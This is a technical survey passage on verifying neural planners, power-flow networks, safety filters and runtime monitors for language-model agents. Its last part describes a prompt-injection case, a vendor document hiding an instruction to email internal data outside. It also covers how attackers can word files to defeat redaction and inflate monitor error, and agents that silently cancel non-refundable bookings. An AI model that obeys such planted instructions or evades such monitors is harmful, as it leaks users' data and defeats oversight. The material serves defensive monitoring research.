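The tool tests only one concrete version of each abstract path. If that version is spurious, another one from a different start state may still be a real violation. Checking all of them at once would require a query with one copy of the network per step, which the method is designed to avoid. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds a violation if one exists, even without this check. The abstraction can never exclude a real violation, so the loop can't stop with the answer "safe", and further splitting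 eventually finds the violation. The method is therefore complete, although it may take impractically long to finish.

### The 2023 results

The 2023 experiment used 27 trained planners. Their tasks involved towers of four, six and eight blocks, a sliding-tile puzzle, and a truck that has to carry packages over a bridge without overloading it. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each run had a 12-hour limit. With witness splitting, the results were as follows.

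| units per hidden layer | proved safe | found unsafe | undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| total | 14 | 6 | 7 |

Proof times ranged from nine seconds, for four blocks and 16 units, to almost 12 hours, for a tile puzzle and 64 units. The longest proof needed 128 predicates. All six violations had at most four steps.

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the planners into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and ran six of its methods. These included bounded model checking, k-induction combined with predicate abstraction, and IC3, which builds an invariant piece by piece. None of them proved any planner safe, though together they found the same six violations. The best nuXmv method was about 10 to 20 times faster than the new tool on three of the six, but slower on the truck planners. Since nuXmv has no special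 support for neural networks, the comparison mainly shows how much a specialised solver matters. It is weaker evidence about k-induction or IC3, which might do better with such a solver.

Two design choices account for much of the tool's success. It first explores the abstract states that agree with the unsafety condition on the most predicates. Without this ordering, it settled seven fewer planners. Its refinement also separates the witness from the state where the planner disagreed. With a cruder refinement that separates that state from all others, it settled three fewer.

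These networks are small and each selects one action from a short list, so a scheduler with thousands of on/off decisions would need a different encoding.

### Chance in the environment

A blocks robot that drops a block once in a hundred moves will eventually overfill its table, so an analysis that treats every possible outcome alike classifies it as unsafe. It is more useful to know how likely a violation is in the worst case. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to answer this. The planner still chooses one action in each state, but each action has outcomes with known probabilities. The analysis assumes the worst start state and the worst case for anything the model leaves open without giving probabilities.

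The highest probability of reaching an unsafe abstract state is never below the true value, so the abstraction gives an upper bound. Paths that the tool has confirmed with the network give the lower bound.

Confirming a violation is harder than before because one path is rarely enough. Suppose the operator tolerates a 0.2 probability of reaching an unsafe state, and the abstraction contains two unsafe paths, each with probability 0.15. If both can begin in the same concrete start state, their total probability is 0.3, which exceeds the limit, and the planner fails. If they need different start states, these paths give no start state a risk above 0.15. The tool therefore looks for a common start state and, if it finds none, adds predicates that separate the start states.

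The experiment covered 32 cases, again with 12 hours each. The tool brought the two bounds to within 0.05 of each other in 16 of them. The following examples are planners trained to ignore the cost of moves.

| problem | units per hidden layer | probability of reaching an unsafe state | time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 s |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 s |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 h |
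| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 h |

In ten of the 16 finished cases the planner was almost certain to reach an unsafe state, and in the other six the risk was at least 0.17. So the experiment shows that the tool can measure a substantial risk, but in no case did it prove that a planner's risk was small. In ten of the unfinished cases the bounds on the risk were still 0.1 and 1, too wide to be of much use.

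Planners that may select only from the currently possible actions were especially difficult to verify, and verification ran out of time or memory in nine of the 13 such cases. This limitation matters in practice because blocking impossible actions is a common way to make training easier. Five general probabilistic model checkers did much worse on the same problems. One of them, in one setting, solved a single case in 180 seconds, while the new tool took less than 80.

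### Planners that choose at random

Randomness can come from the planner's policy instead of the environment. For such policies, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* bounds the probability of each action in one decision, then extends these bounds to a whole plan. It groups continuous states into regions and builds an interval Markov decision process, in which every transition has a range of possible probabilities. Solving this model for the worst values in each range gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

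Small errors in these ranges accumulate over multiple steps. Suppose going forward causes a crash, and the planner goes forward with probability 5% in every state, but the method's upper bound on that probability is 6.3%. Over ten steps, the bound on the risk of a crash is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%, while the true risk is about 40%. The method therefore keeps splitting a region until the range for every action is narrower than a chosen width.

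The shape of the regions also affects the bound. For a controller that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, one run with rectangular regions gave a useless bound of 0.63, while octagons, which can follow slanted boundaries, gave exactly 0. Both runs took about half an hour. For a car following another car over seven steps, the bounds ranged from 0.62, after 29 minutes with coarse rectangles, to 0.03, after two and a half hours with finer octagons. The horizons in these tests were generally the longest the method could handle in three hours, which for a pendulum was six steps. Unlike the 2026 method, this one doesn't give a lower bound.

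### Policies built from decision trees

A decision tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which names an action. A tree for the blocks robot could use a single test, storing a block if t ≥ 2 and unstacking one otherwise. The proof is very short because t is at most 1 in the "unstack" leaf, so it is at most 2 after the move, and the "store" leaf only lowers t. Each leaf is a box in input space with one fixed action, so no solver has to handle ReLU units.

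*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tracks the states that a decision tree can reach in a continuous environment. It starts with a box containing all the start states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, moves each piece according to the action the tree chooses there and the laws of motion, and repeats. The cuts are exact, but the motion step is approximate because the new set of states is rarely a box and the method has to enclose it in one. An "unsafe" verdict may therefore be a false alarm. When the analysis finds a violation, *VESPA* traces it back to earlier states and trains the tree further from there.

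In the CartPole test, a cart has to balance a pole for 200 steps. Six trees and tree-based policies had nearly perfect average scores, but none of them could be proved safe for the full 200 steps. One tree failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions, a flaw that a test with a thousand runs would almost certainly miss. All six passed a ten-step check, the length used in earlier proofs for tree policies.

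Further training raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, but no policy reached 200. In most runs the verifier ran out of memory, because every threshold cuts the boxes into more pieces. On a second problem, where a car must swing back and forth to climb out of a valley, the verifier proved in 53 of 60 runs that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every allowed start. The same training without the traced-back states succeeded in 46 runs, so most of the success came from repeated training and checking.

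Tree-based policies can also be verified for plans of any length. König and colleagues mention 2024 work in which Jain and colleagues did this by combining policy predicate abstraction with a solver for tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many trees.

### What each method needs to know about the environment

All of these proofs depend on a model of how the environment responds to an action, and the methods differ in the kind of model they accept.

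| Method | Policy | Environment model | Length of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounded model checking | any that the solver can encode | rules linking each state to the next | up to L steps |
| policy predicate abstraction | ReLU network, one action per step | whole-number variables with fixed limits, linear rules, several outcomes allowed | any |
| its probabilistic extension | the same | the same, with a probability for each chance outcome | any |
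| interval abstraction for random choices | ReLU network that outputs probabilities | known equations of motion, one outcome per action | up to k steps |
| box propagation for trees | decision tree | known equations of motion, one outcome per action | up to a fixed number of steps |

The whole-number models suit puzzles, stock counts and job queues, where the designer can write down the rules exactly. A robot's speed or a generator's temperature varies continuously, so someone would have to divide its range into discrete steps before using policy predicate abstraction in its present form. The last two methods accept continuous quantities directly, but they cover only a fixed horizon and assume that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If real outcomes vary, the model has to include that variation before the proof applies to the real system.

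## Learned optimisers: measuring and reducing worst-case violation

Some planners imitate an optimisation solver. The solver gives good answers but is too slow to run in real time, so engineers run it in advance on thousands of examples and train a network to predict its answers. The solver's answers satisfy every constraint, but the network only approximates them, and a small error can push a quantity past its limit. In a power grid this violation has a physical size, so V* is a number of megawatts (MW) instead of a count of broken rules.

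### The worst demand for a power grid

Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing how much each generator produces so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, without exceeding the limit of any generator or line. Suppose a town needs between 60 and 100 MW. A cheap generator can produce up to 70 MW, and an expensive one covers the rest. The solver sets the cheap generator to the demand d or to 70, whichever is smaller. A network trained on these answers might instead compute

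p = d − 0.9 · ReLU(d − 68).

At d = 80 this gives 69.2 MW, which satisfies the constraint and is close to the best answer. At d = 100 it gives 71.2 MW, so the worst-case violation V* is 1.2 MW. The average violation is only 0.18 MW if all demands are equally likely.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) measured V* for grids with up to 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. They modelled each grid with direct-current (DC) power flow, a linear approximation. Each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and they used a MILP to search this whole region for the demand with the largest violation. The results for generator limits, averaged over five networks per grid, were as follows.

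| Buses | total load at maximum | average violation in tests | largest violation in 100,000 samples | worst case from the MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 MW | 0.07 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW |
| 39 | 6,254 MW | 0.71 MW | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW |
| 118 | 4,242 MW | 8.21 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
| 300 | 23,526 MW | 15.33 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst violation is almost a quarter of the total load and nearly seven times the largest in the samples. For the line limits on the same grid, the largest violation was 15.6 MW in the samples and 510.8 MW in the MILP solution. On a 57-bus grid, the MILP found that no demand in the region overloads a line. The calculations took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

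The networks predict the output of every generator except one, which has to make up the difference between demand and the output of the others. The prediction errors for the other generators add up at this one, so it had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks.

To keep the MILP small, Venzke and colleagues fixed every hidden unit that was always on or always off in the samples, which was more than half of the units. This weakens the guarantee because a unit that never switches in the samples may switch elsewhere in the region, and the MILP could then miss a worse demand. A strict certificate would require fixing only units whose computed limits rule out switching.

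The same approach can measure how far the network's answer is from the solver's if the MILP also includes the conditions that define an optimal answer. On the 39-bus grid, a generator setting could be wrong by 64% of the generator's range, although the error in the samples was at most 6%. The added conditions made the problem much harder, and the MILPs for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids did not finish within three hours.

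The worst-case demands were at the edges of the region. When the researchers certified the same networks only for loads between 68% and 92% of the maximum, the worst-case figures on three grids fell below a fifth of their original values. In the town example, lowering the top demand from 100 to 92 MW reduces V* from 1.2 to 0.4 MW. An operator can therefore get a better guarantee by training the network on a wider region than the one where it will run. This requires solved examples outside the operating region, which may not exist, because the power-flow problem often had no solution above 100% of maximum load.

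### Training against the bound

The simplest way to use a counterexample is to add it to the training data. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did this for their classifier of safe and unsafe grid states, which improved both accuracy and robustness on a nine-bus grid. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) added the grid's physical equations to the training and obtained lower worst-case violations than ordinary training. Neither method directly minimises a bound that covers the whole region.

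In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) do minimise such a bound. They work with the full alternating-current (AC) equations, in which power is a product of voltages and currents. Their main network predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then convert these voltages into line currents and generator outputs.

During training, a fast CROWN-style backward pass computes an upper bound on each violation over the whole range of demands, using McCormick inequalities to relax the products of voltages and currents. The average of these bounds becomes a penalty, which gradient steps reduce together with the prediction error. The penalty is off for the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, then covers voltages and line currents, and after pass 300 also covers generator output. This order helps because narrower ranges for the voltages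 and currents tighten the relaxation of their products.

After training, α,β-CROWN checks whether the network's violation stays within a permitted limit, and a binary search over that limit gives an upper bound on the worst-case violation. The table compares networks trained with and without the penalty. Values are in per-unit, meaning multiples of a reference power or voltage.

| Buses | largest generator power violation in 5,000 tests | proven bound on that violation | proven bound on voltage violation |
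|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118 | 1.21 → 1.48 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300 | 3.80 → 3.70 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

The bounds on line violations also fell by a factor of at least seven, and on the 57-bus grid the bound reached 0.

With the penalty, an operator can prove much tighter bounds on the worst-case violation, but these results don't show that the true worst case improved. On the 793-bus grid, V* for generator power was somewhere between 0.75 and 3,820 without the penalty, and between 0.76 and 4.66 with it. The largest violations found in tests hardly changed, rising slightly on three of the four grids. Giraud and colleagues attribute the very high bounds for the ordinary networks partly to loose relaxations and to time limits of 100 or 300 seconds, which stopped the search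 early.

The penalty increased training time on the 793-bus grid from 20 hours to 28. The generation cost stayed about as close to optimal as before, changing by at most two percentage points, but the solution's average accuracy in matching active power demand at individual loads fell from 89.5% to 84.9%. Because the penalty is an average, it can also leave a few large violations. On the 118-bus grid, the bound was below 0.5% of capacity for more than 70% of the generator constraints but almost 11% for one generator.

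A second design predicts only the generator settings and uses a conventional power-flow program to compute the rest. Its proven bounds on generator power fell by 45% to 89%. This design always meets demand exactly, but the verifier can't analyse the program's repeated calculations, so it can't certify the line flows.

All the outputs in these power-flow studies are continuous. For a planner with on/off decisions, the penalty would have to act on the scores rather than on the number of broken rules, for example by pushing each score away from its threshold.

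A loose bound would then make the planner more cautious than necessary. In Example A, the score never exceeds 2, so the planner is already safe with a threshold of 2.2, but the triangle LP gives a bound of 3. If training can only scale the score, it has to shrink the score by 27% before the LP certifies the planner, which lowers the true maximum to 1.47. With the SDP bound of 2.414, shrinking the score by 9% is enough.

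Making a network sparser can also tighten the bounds. If fewer inputs feed into a unit, the computed range of its weighted sum is usually narrower, so fewer units remain undecided. Venzke and colleagues set 80% of the weights to 0 during training, and Giraud and colleagues set 50%. Both teams made every network they tested sparse, so their results don't show how much this reduced accuracy.

### A certified map to on/off decisions

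*Certified Inductive Synthesis for Online Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Zamponi, Incerto and colleagues, 2025) certifies a planner whose outputs are binary. In the test problem, a vehicle moves towards a target around a rectangular obstacle. At each step, binary variables record which sides of the obstacle the vehicle is on, and continuous variables give its velocity. The planner maps the starting position to a full set of binary values, and a conventional solver then computes the continuous ones. A set of binary values is feasible if at least one choice of the continuous variables satisfies every constraint.

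The method is counterexample-guided synthesis, which alternates between building a planner and searching for cases where it fails. For example, suppose the starting position θ lies between 0 and 1, and the planner decides only whether to pass the obstacle on the left or the right. Passing on the left is feasible if θ ≤ 0.6, and passing on the right is feasible if θ ≥ 0.4.

1. The first planner always passes on the left. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether any θ makes this infeasible and returns 0.8.
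2. The method solves the full problem at 0.8 and at some other points, and uses the answers to split the range. Suppose it splits at 0.7, with left below and right above.
3. Z3 proves that the upper part is feasible everywhere but finds a counterexample at 0.65 in the lower part.
4. The method splits the lower part at 0.5 and assigns right to the piece between 0.5 and 0.7. Z3 now finds no counterexample in any part, so V* = 0 over the whole range.

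The result is a decision tree with a separate proof for each leaf. The loop ends easily here because both choices work between 0.4 and 0.6, so any split in that interval will do. If left were feasible only up to 0.5 and right only from 0.5, the split would have to be at exactly 0.5, and the loop might never find it.

Zamponi and colleagues built trees for two versions of the vehicle problem, one in which the motor ignores weak commands and one in which the vehicle has inertia. They used 1,000 starting states to compare these trees with an ordinary decision tree and a random forest, which combines several trees.

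| Problem | Planner | infeasible | optimal to within 0.01% | at least 5% worse than optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak commands ignored | certified tree | 0 | 820 | 87 |
| | ordinary tree | 22 | 899 | 12 |
| | random forest | 24 | 905 | 11 |
| inertia | certified tree | 0 | 979 | 1 |
| | ordinary tree | 12 | 981 | 0 |
| | random forest | 6 | 975 | 4 |

The certificate reduced quality somewhat on the first problem and hardly at all on the second. Fixing the binary variables in advance reduced the median solving time by 92% and 97% compared with solving the whole problem.

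The proof shows that a legal way to complete the plan exists, but the solver still has to find it. With inertia, the remaining problem is convex, and standard solvers handle it reliably. In the other version, the problem is not convex, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that a fast solver will succeed, although the solver did succeed in all 1,000 tests.

Scale is the main obstacle. The two problems have only two and four input parameters, and their formulations contain 19 and 24 binary variables. Z3 has to prove that suitable continuous values exist for every starting state in a leaf, which can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. If Z3 does not reach an answer within a time limit, the method stops it and splits the leaf again. The researchers ran the procedure several times for each part of the region and kept the best tree.

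### Learned job schedulers

An earlier certification effort examined a much larger network with a simpler output. In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) studied Decima, a scheduler for shared computing clusters that was also used to test Marabou. Decima scores each stage of work that is ready to run and starts the highest-scoring one.

The rule is again that users can't gain by misstating what their jobs need. The owner of a job that Decima would not choose next can overstate the job's total duration and number of tasks by a factor of up to 20. Decima breaks the rule if any stage of that job then gets the highest score. Users who could gain this way would have a reason to lie, and everyone else's jobs would wait longer.

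Decima passes information between connected stages, and writing out these steps gives a network of 140 layers. Forward bounds are very loose at this depth, so the verifier also works backwards from the assumption that the rule is broken. In one small example, breaking the rule would require a hidden unit to be at most −1.5, but the inputs keep it between −0.1 and 1, so a violation is impossible.

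Wu and colleagues tested 298 cases, chosen because the two leading jobs had similar scores. With a limit of one hour per case, forward bounds followed by a MILP solver settled 233 cases, and adding the backward passes raised this to 275. For 20 cases, they report a counterexample in which the user gains by lying. As with Marabou, each proof covers one set of jobs, and only the exaggerated numbers can vary.

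There is little evidence for planners with many binary outputs. Decima makes one choice at a time, and the certified trees handle about twenty binary variables, whereas the power schedule of Za'ter and colleagues has 3,672.

### Repair, projection and masking

A final step after the network can guarantee that some rules are met. In the town example, the operator can clamp the cheap generator to 70 MW whenever the network outputs a higher value, and the expensive generator then supplies 30 MW instead of 28.8 MW. Giraud and colleagues suggest clamping for generator settings, which an operator controls directly. Clamping doesn't work for line flows and most voltages, because these follow from the physics.

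Clamping can also leave demand unmet. If the network sets the cheap generator to 60 MW when demand is 100 MW, clamping doesn't change the setting because it is within the generator's limits. But if the expensive generator can produce only 35 MW, the town is 5 MW short.

For the corridor, a repair step can replace robot B's instruction x_B with x_B(1 − x_A). Robot B then waits whenever A enters, so V* = 0 for any network, and there is no need to analyse the weights. However, A always goes first when the network outputs "enter" for both, even if B's task is more urgent.

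Repairs become harder when the rules interact. The schedule off, on, on, off, off breaks the three-hour rule for a generator, and switching the generator on in hour 4 fixes it. But if only two generators may run at once and two others are running in that hour, this repair breaks another rule. Projection takes all the rules into account by finding the legal plan closest to the network's proposal. With on/off decisions, however, it is an integer program and may be as slow as the solver that the network replaced. The designer still has to show that a legal plan always exists, that the repair finds it in time, and that the repaired plan isn't too expensive.

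Action masking removes illegal actions before the planner compares their scores. For the blocks robot, a mask that forbids "unstack" when two blocks are on the table keeps a third block off the table, whatever the network's scores are. However, a mask that checks only the next state can leave the planner with no legal action, as when a robot is already moving too fast to stop. The designer therefore has to prove that each permitted action leads to a state where another safe action is available.

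### A learned safety filter

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prove this for continuous actions. The filter takes an action from any controller and replaces it with the closest one that satisfies a set of linear limits. Finding that action means solving a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function within those limits. The limits are set by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards.

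For example, suppose a robot at position x moves by u, and its position must always stay between −1 and 1. The filter has learned the limit u ≤ 0.9 − 0.9x, and a matching one for the other direction. If the robot is at 0.5 and the controller proposes a move of 0.8, the filter reduces it to 0.45 and the robot stops at 0.95. In general,

x + u ≤ 0.9 + 0.1x ≤ 1,

so a robot that starts in the permitted range can never leave it at the upper end. This property is called persistent safety. If training had produced the limit u ≤ 0.95 − 0.9x instead, a robot at x = 1 could move to 1.05.

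To check persistent safety in general, the method looks for the state and proposed action that take the system furthest outside the safe set. The filter's output is itself the answer to an optimisation problem, so the method replaces that problem with conditions that identify its solution. For a single limit L and a proposed action û, these are

u = û − μ, μ ≥ 0, u ≤ L, μ(L − u) = 0.

The last condition means the filter changes the proposal only as far as the limit requires. Like the exact encoding of a ReLU, this condition requires a product to equal 0, so lifting turns the whole search into an SDP. If the SDP proves that the largest violation is at most 0, the filter is persistently safe for every starting state in the set and every proposed action.

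Yin and colleagues don't report the value of this SDP bound for any filter they trained, and their evidence of safety comes from simulations. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, with strong noise in the controller, the unfiltered system broke a limit in 85% of steps. An ordinary network trained as a filter reduced this to 9.6%, and the learned quadratic program broke no limits in 100 runs. The learned program also needed about 1/36 as much computation per step as a conventional filter, whose solver failed at this noise level.

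These tests don't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. The certificate needs a linear model of the system, but training doesn't use a model and the simulated cart is nonlinear. The proof also assumes that the quadratic program has a solution and that the filter solves it fully. In practice, the filter gets much of its speed by stopping after a few solver steps, such as ten.

Extending the certificate to on/off actions would require a different argument, because the conditions above identify the solution only when the filter's problem is convex. A simple repair rule such as x_B(1 − x_A) avoids this difficulty because it is an explicit formula. A MILP can include it directly and check whether the repaired planner keeps the system in a safe set.

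## Bounding the violation probability of tool-using agents

A safety filter can enforce a limit no matter which controller proposes the actions, and the monitor that checks a language-model agent's tool calls works the same way. Its guarantee has to hold for any call the model might propose, so nobody needs to analyse the model's weights.

An agent's record contains every call so far, but some facts about those calls are uncertain, such as whether a file contains personal data. Detectors and past failure rates supply a probability for each uncertain fact, but usually no information about how the facts are correlated. V* for an agent is therefore the highest probability of a violation under any correlation that fits those probabilities, whereas for a network planner it was a maximum over inputs.

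### Rules over known facts

When every fact is certain, the monitor only needs logic. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE, whose rules are in Datalog, a language from database research. Suppose an agent has to summarise a vendor's document, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, reads a sensitive file and tries to send an email. FORGE records these events in a graph that links each event to the later ones it may have influenced, and applies three rules:

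- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries secrets if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries secrets.
- An email to an outside address may not be both tainted and carry secrets.

FORGE blocks this email without analysing why the model tried to send it. Datalog always gives a single answer, in time polynomial in the number of recorded facts. The guarantee holds if the monitor intercepts every action, the recorded facts are true, and the rules express what the user wants.

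Without such a monitor, violations can go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that cancel non-refundable bookings. The booking tool accepts any well-formed request, so the cancellation succeeds without an error.

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into rules. *NOMOS* (2026) automates this step and produces gates that decide in microseconds without calling a language model. PolicyGuard instead has a language model review each call that changes data. In a reimplementation, the reviews added 347 model calls over 250 simulated airline conversations and made the simulations 74% slower. A deterministic gate avoids these model calls, but it also enforces any mistakes in the translation. *ToolGuardian* (2026) therefore treats its rules as a specification that still needs testing, not as proof that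 the policy is complete.

Some policies can't be enforced by any gate of this kind. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) and *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) study these limits in different ways. Ray proves that a gate which never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite step. Such a gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient, but not a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It can't recall a payment already sent, and blocking the payment would also stop agents that were about to confirm.

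Even checking whether a set of rules can ever block anything is undecidable if the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up. It is decidable for a class of rules in which counters only increase and are compared with fixed numbers, and this class includes payment limits.

Blocking a call can also leave the agent with no way to finish its task. He et al. have the agent write a structured plan and verify it against the rules before any tool runs. The verified plan guides the agent when the monitor blocks a call. In their benchmarks, the agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives and broke no rules.

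### Rules over uncertain facts

When facts are uncertain, Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the detectors' probabilities instead of applying a threshold to each one. They assign each command a rule for how sensitive data moves through it.

| Operation | The new file is sensitive if |
|---|---|
| copy | the source is sensitive |
| merge | at least one source is sensitive |
| redact | the source is sensitive and the redaction fails |
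| create an empty file | never |

In the main example, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b, copies the merged file and sends the copy to an outside vendor. A detector gives a 90% chance that file a is sensitive and a 20% chance that file b is. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

Let a, b and r be 0/1 variables for "a is sensitive", "b is sensitive" and "the redaction fails". The redacted file is sensitive if i = ar equals 1, and the file that the agent sends is sensitive if

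t = i + b − ib

equals 1. V* is the highest possible probability that t = 1.

### The worst correlation

The exact method is a linear program whose variables are the probabilities of each combination of true and false facts. Combinations that contradict the rules get probability 0, the probabilities of the others must add up to 1, and the chances that a, b and r are true must match the given figures. The example has six facts, counting the intermediate files, so there are 64 combinations. The rules allow only eight, and a worst-case solution gives nonzero probability to four of those.

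| a sensitive | redaction fails | b sensitive | probability | leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.1 | yes |
| yes | no | yes | 0.2 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 | no |
| no | no | no | 0.1 | no |

The probability of a leak is 0.3. No correlation can make it higher, because a leak requires either a failed redaction or a sensitive file b. This means t is at most r + b in every combination, so the probability that t = 1 is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

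If the three facts were independent, the redacted file would be sensitive with probability 0.09, and the probability of a leak would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272. A monitor that blocks calls with a risk of 30% or more would allow this email under the independence assumption but block it under the worst-case calculation.

The difference can be much larger when the agent redacts the same file twice with the same tool. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, then assuming independence, the chance that both fail is 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the risk may still be 10%. *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified medical example in which the chance of heart disease is 0.07% assuming independence, but between 1.5% and 2.1% given the known correlations.

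The probabilities can also be given as ranges. If the redaction tool fails between 5% and 20% of the time, the linear program uses 20%, and the worst-case violation probability rises from 30% to 40%.

### A relaxation over pairs of facts

With 40 facts there are about a trillion combinations, too many for a monitor that has to answer before the call runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite program (SDP) that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This is the moment matrix from lifting, and for 40 facts it has 41 rows. They prove that any Datalog rule can be broken into steps with at most two inputs, so each step becomes a linear equation in the matrix:

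P(i) = P(a and r)
P(t) = P(i) + P(b) − P(i and b).

As with the earlier SDPs, the bound is never below V*.

The published constraints leave the bound looser than necessary. For two facts with probabilities p and q, the semidefinite condition lets the pair's entry differ from pq by up to √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). For a and r, both pq and this margin are 0.09. P(a and r) can therefore be as high as 0.18, although the redaction fails only 10% of the time. The redacted file then has P(i) = 0.18, and the smallest value allowed for the second pair is

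P(i and b) = 0.18 × 0.2 − √(0.18 × 0.82 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ −0.118,

a negative probability. The bound on a leak is 0.18 + 0.2 + 0.118 ≈ 0.498. Suitable values for the other entries keep the whole matrix positive semidefinite, so the SDP does reach this value.

A bound of 0.498 is sound, but it would make a monitor with a limit of 0.4 block an email whose true worst case is 0.3. The McCormick inequalities lower the bound to exactly 0.3 here by requiring P(a and r) to be at most 0.1 and P(i and b) to be at least 0. The published program uses McCormick inequalities only to approximate the product of two probabilities when the user has declared how two facts are correlated. The test results show little sign of such loose bounds, perhaps because the software includes inequalities that the published program omits, or because the test traces rarely needed them.

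Copying can also loosen the bound. Suppose an agent makes two copies of a file that has a 10% chance of being sensitive, then merges them. The merged file is sensitive exactly when the original is, so its true risk is 10%. The published equations require each copy to have the same probability of being sensitive as the original, but not to be sensitive in the same cases. The SDP therefore allows the two copies to be sensitive in different cases, which gives a bound of 20% even with the McCormick inequalities. Multiplying the equation "copy = original" by every other variable before taking averages would add the missing constraints and lower the bound to 10%.

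### Tests on agent traces

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the SDP on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 tool-calling traces from ATBench. They excluded traces with more than 12 input facts and rules because they needed the exact linear program for comparison. They generated the detector and redaction probabilities at random, and added a final "send" step to the Intercode traces, which had none.

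A trace is over the limit if its exact worst-case risk is above 20%. In the table, "security" is the share of over-limit traces that the monitor blocked, and "utility" is the share of blocked traces that were over the limit.

| Method | Intercode security | Intercode utility | ATBench security | ATBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Praline | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
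| sampling, assuming independence | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.884 | 1.000 |
| threshold on each fact | 0.716 | 0.986 | 0.835 | 1.000 |

Praline, by Wang and colleagues, computes rough bounds step by step, then uses a solver to narrow them until they are within a chosen distance of the exact bounds. When it reached the 15-second time limit, it returned the rough bounds and blocked some traces unnecessarily. With limits of 50% and 80%, the SDP's security and utility both stayed at 1.000, except on ATBench at 80%, where its utility was 0.983 and Praline's was 0.996.

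A monitor can have a utility of 1.000 and still interrupt the agent often, because a blocked trace counts as correct if some possible correlation would push its risk above the limit, even when its actual risk is much lower.

| Benchmark | average time, Praline | average time, SDP |
|---|---|---|
| Intercode | 1.0 s | 0.22 s |
| ATBench | 7.2 s | 0.30 s |
| side channels | 0.33 s | 1.9 s |

The third benchmark has six problems about whether a compiled program leaks secret values through shared registers. These problems are larger and come with declared correlations, which add constraints to the SDP and make it slower than Praline. Neither method made an error on them.

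In another test, where the input files were declared to be positively correlated, the utility of sampling fell to 0.606 at the 20% limit, while the SDP's was 0.982. Solko-Breslin and colleagues conclude that assuming independence can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it. However, their published constraint for positive correlation only requires P(both) to be at least the product of the two probabilities. This still allows independence, so the worst case can't be lower than the independent estimate, and the result must depend on a stronger form of correlation in the test.

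### Long traces, unfamiliar tools and attackers

The bounds get worse as traces get longer. If an agent merges ten files that each have a 10% chance of being sensitive, the exact worst-case probability that at least one is sensitive is 100%, because each file could be sensitive in a different tenth of cases. If the files were independent, it would be 65%. A better solver can't lower the 100%, because it follows from having no information about the correlations. Users can lower the bound by declaring some correlations. For two files with a 20% chance each, the worst case falls from 40% to 36% if the user declares that they aren't negatively correlated.

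The method also needs a correct rule for every command. If a rule treats a new archive as an empty file, for example, the monitor will count everything inside it as harmless. Copying a file is simple to model, but some shell commands run other commands, and many agents write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance.

Attackers can invalidate the failure rates too. A redaction tool may miss 10% of the sensitive data in ordinary files, but someone who controls a file can word it so the tool misses much more. If the redaction in the main example always failed, the worst case would rise from 30% to 100%, but a monitor that still used the 10% figure would report 30%.

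### Bounds learned from logs

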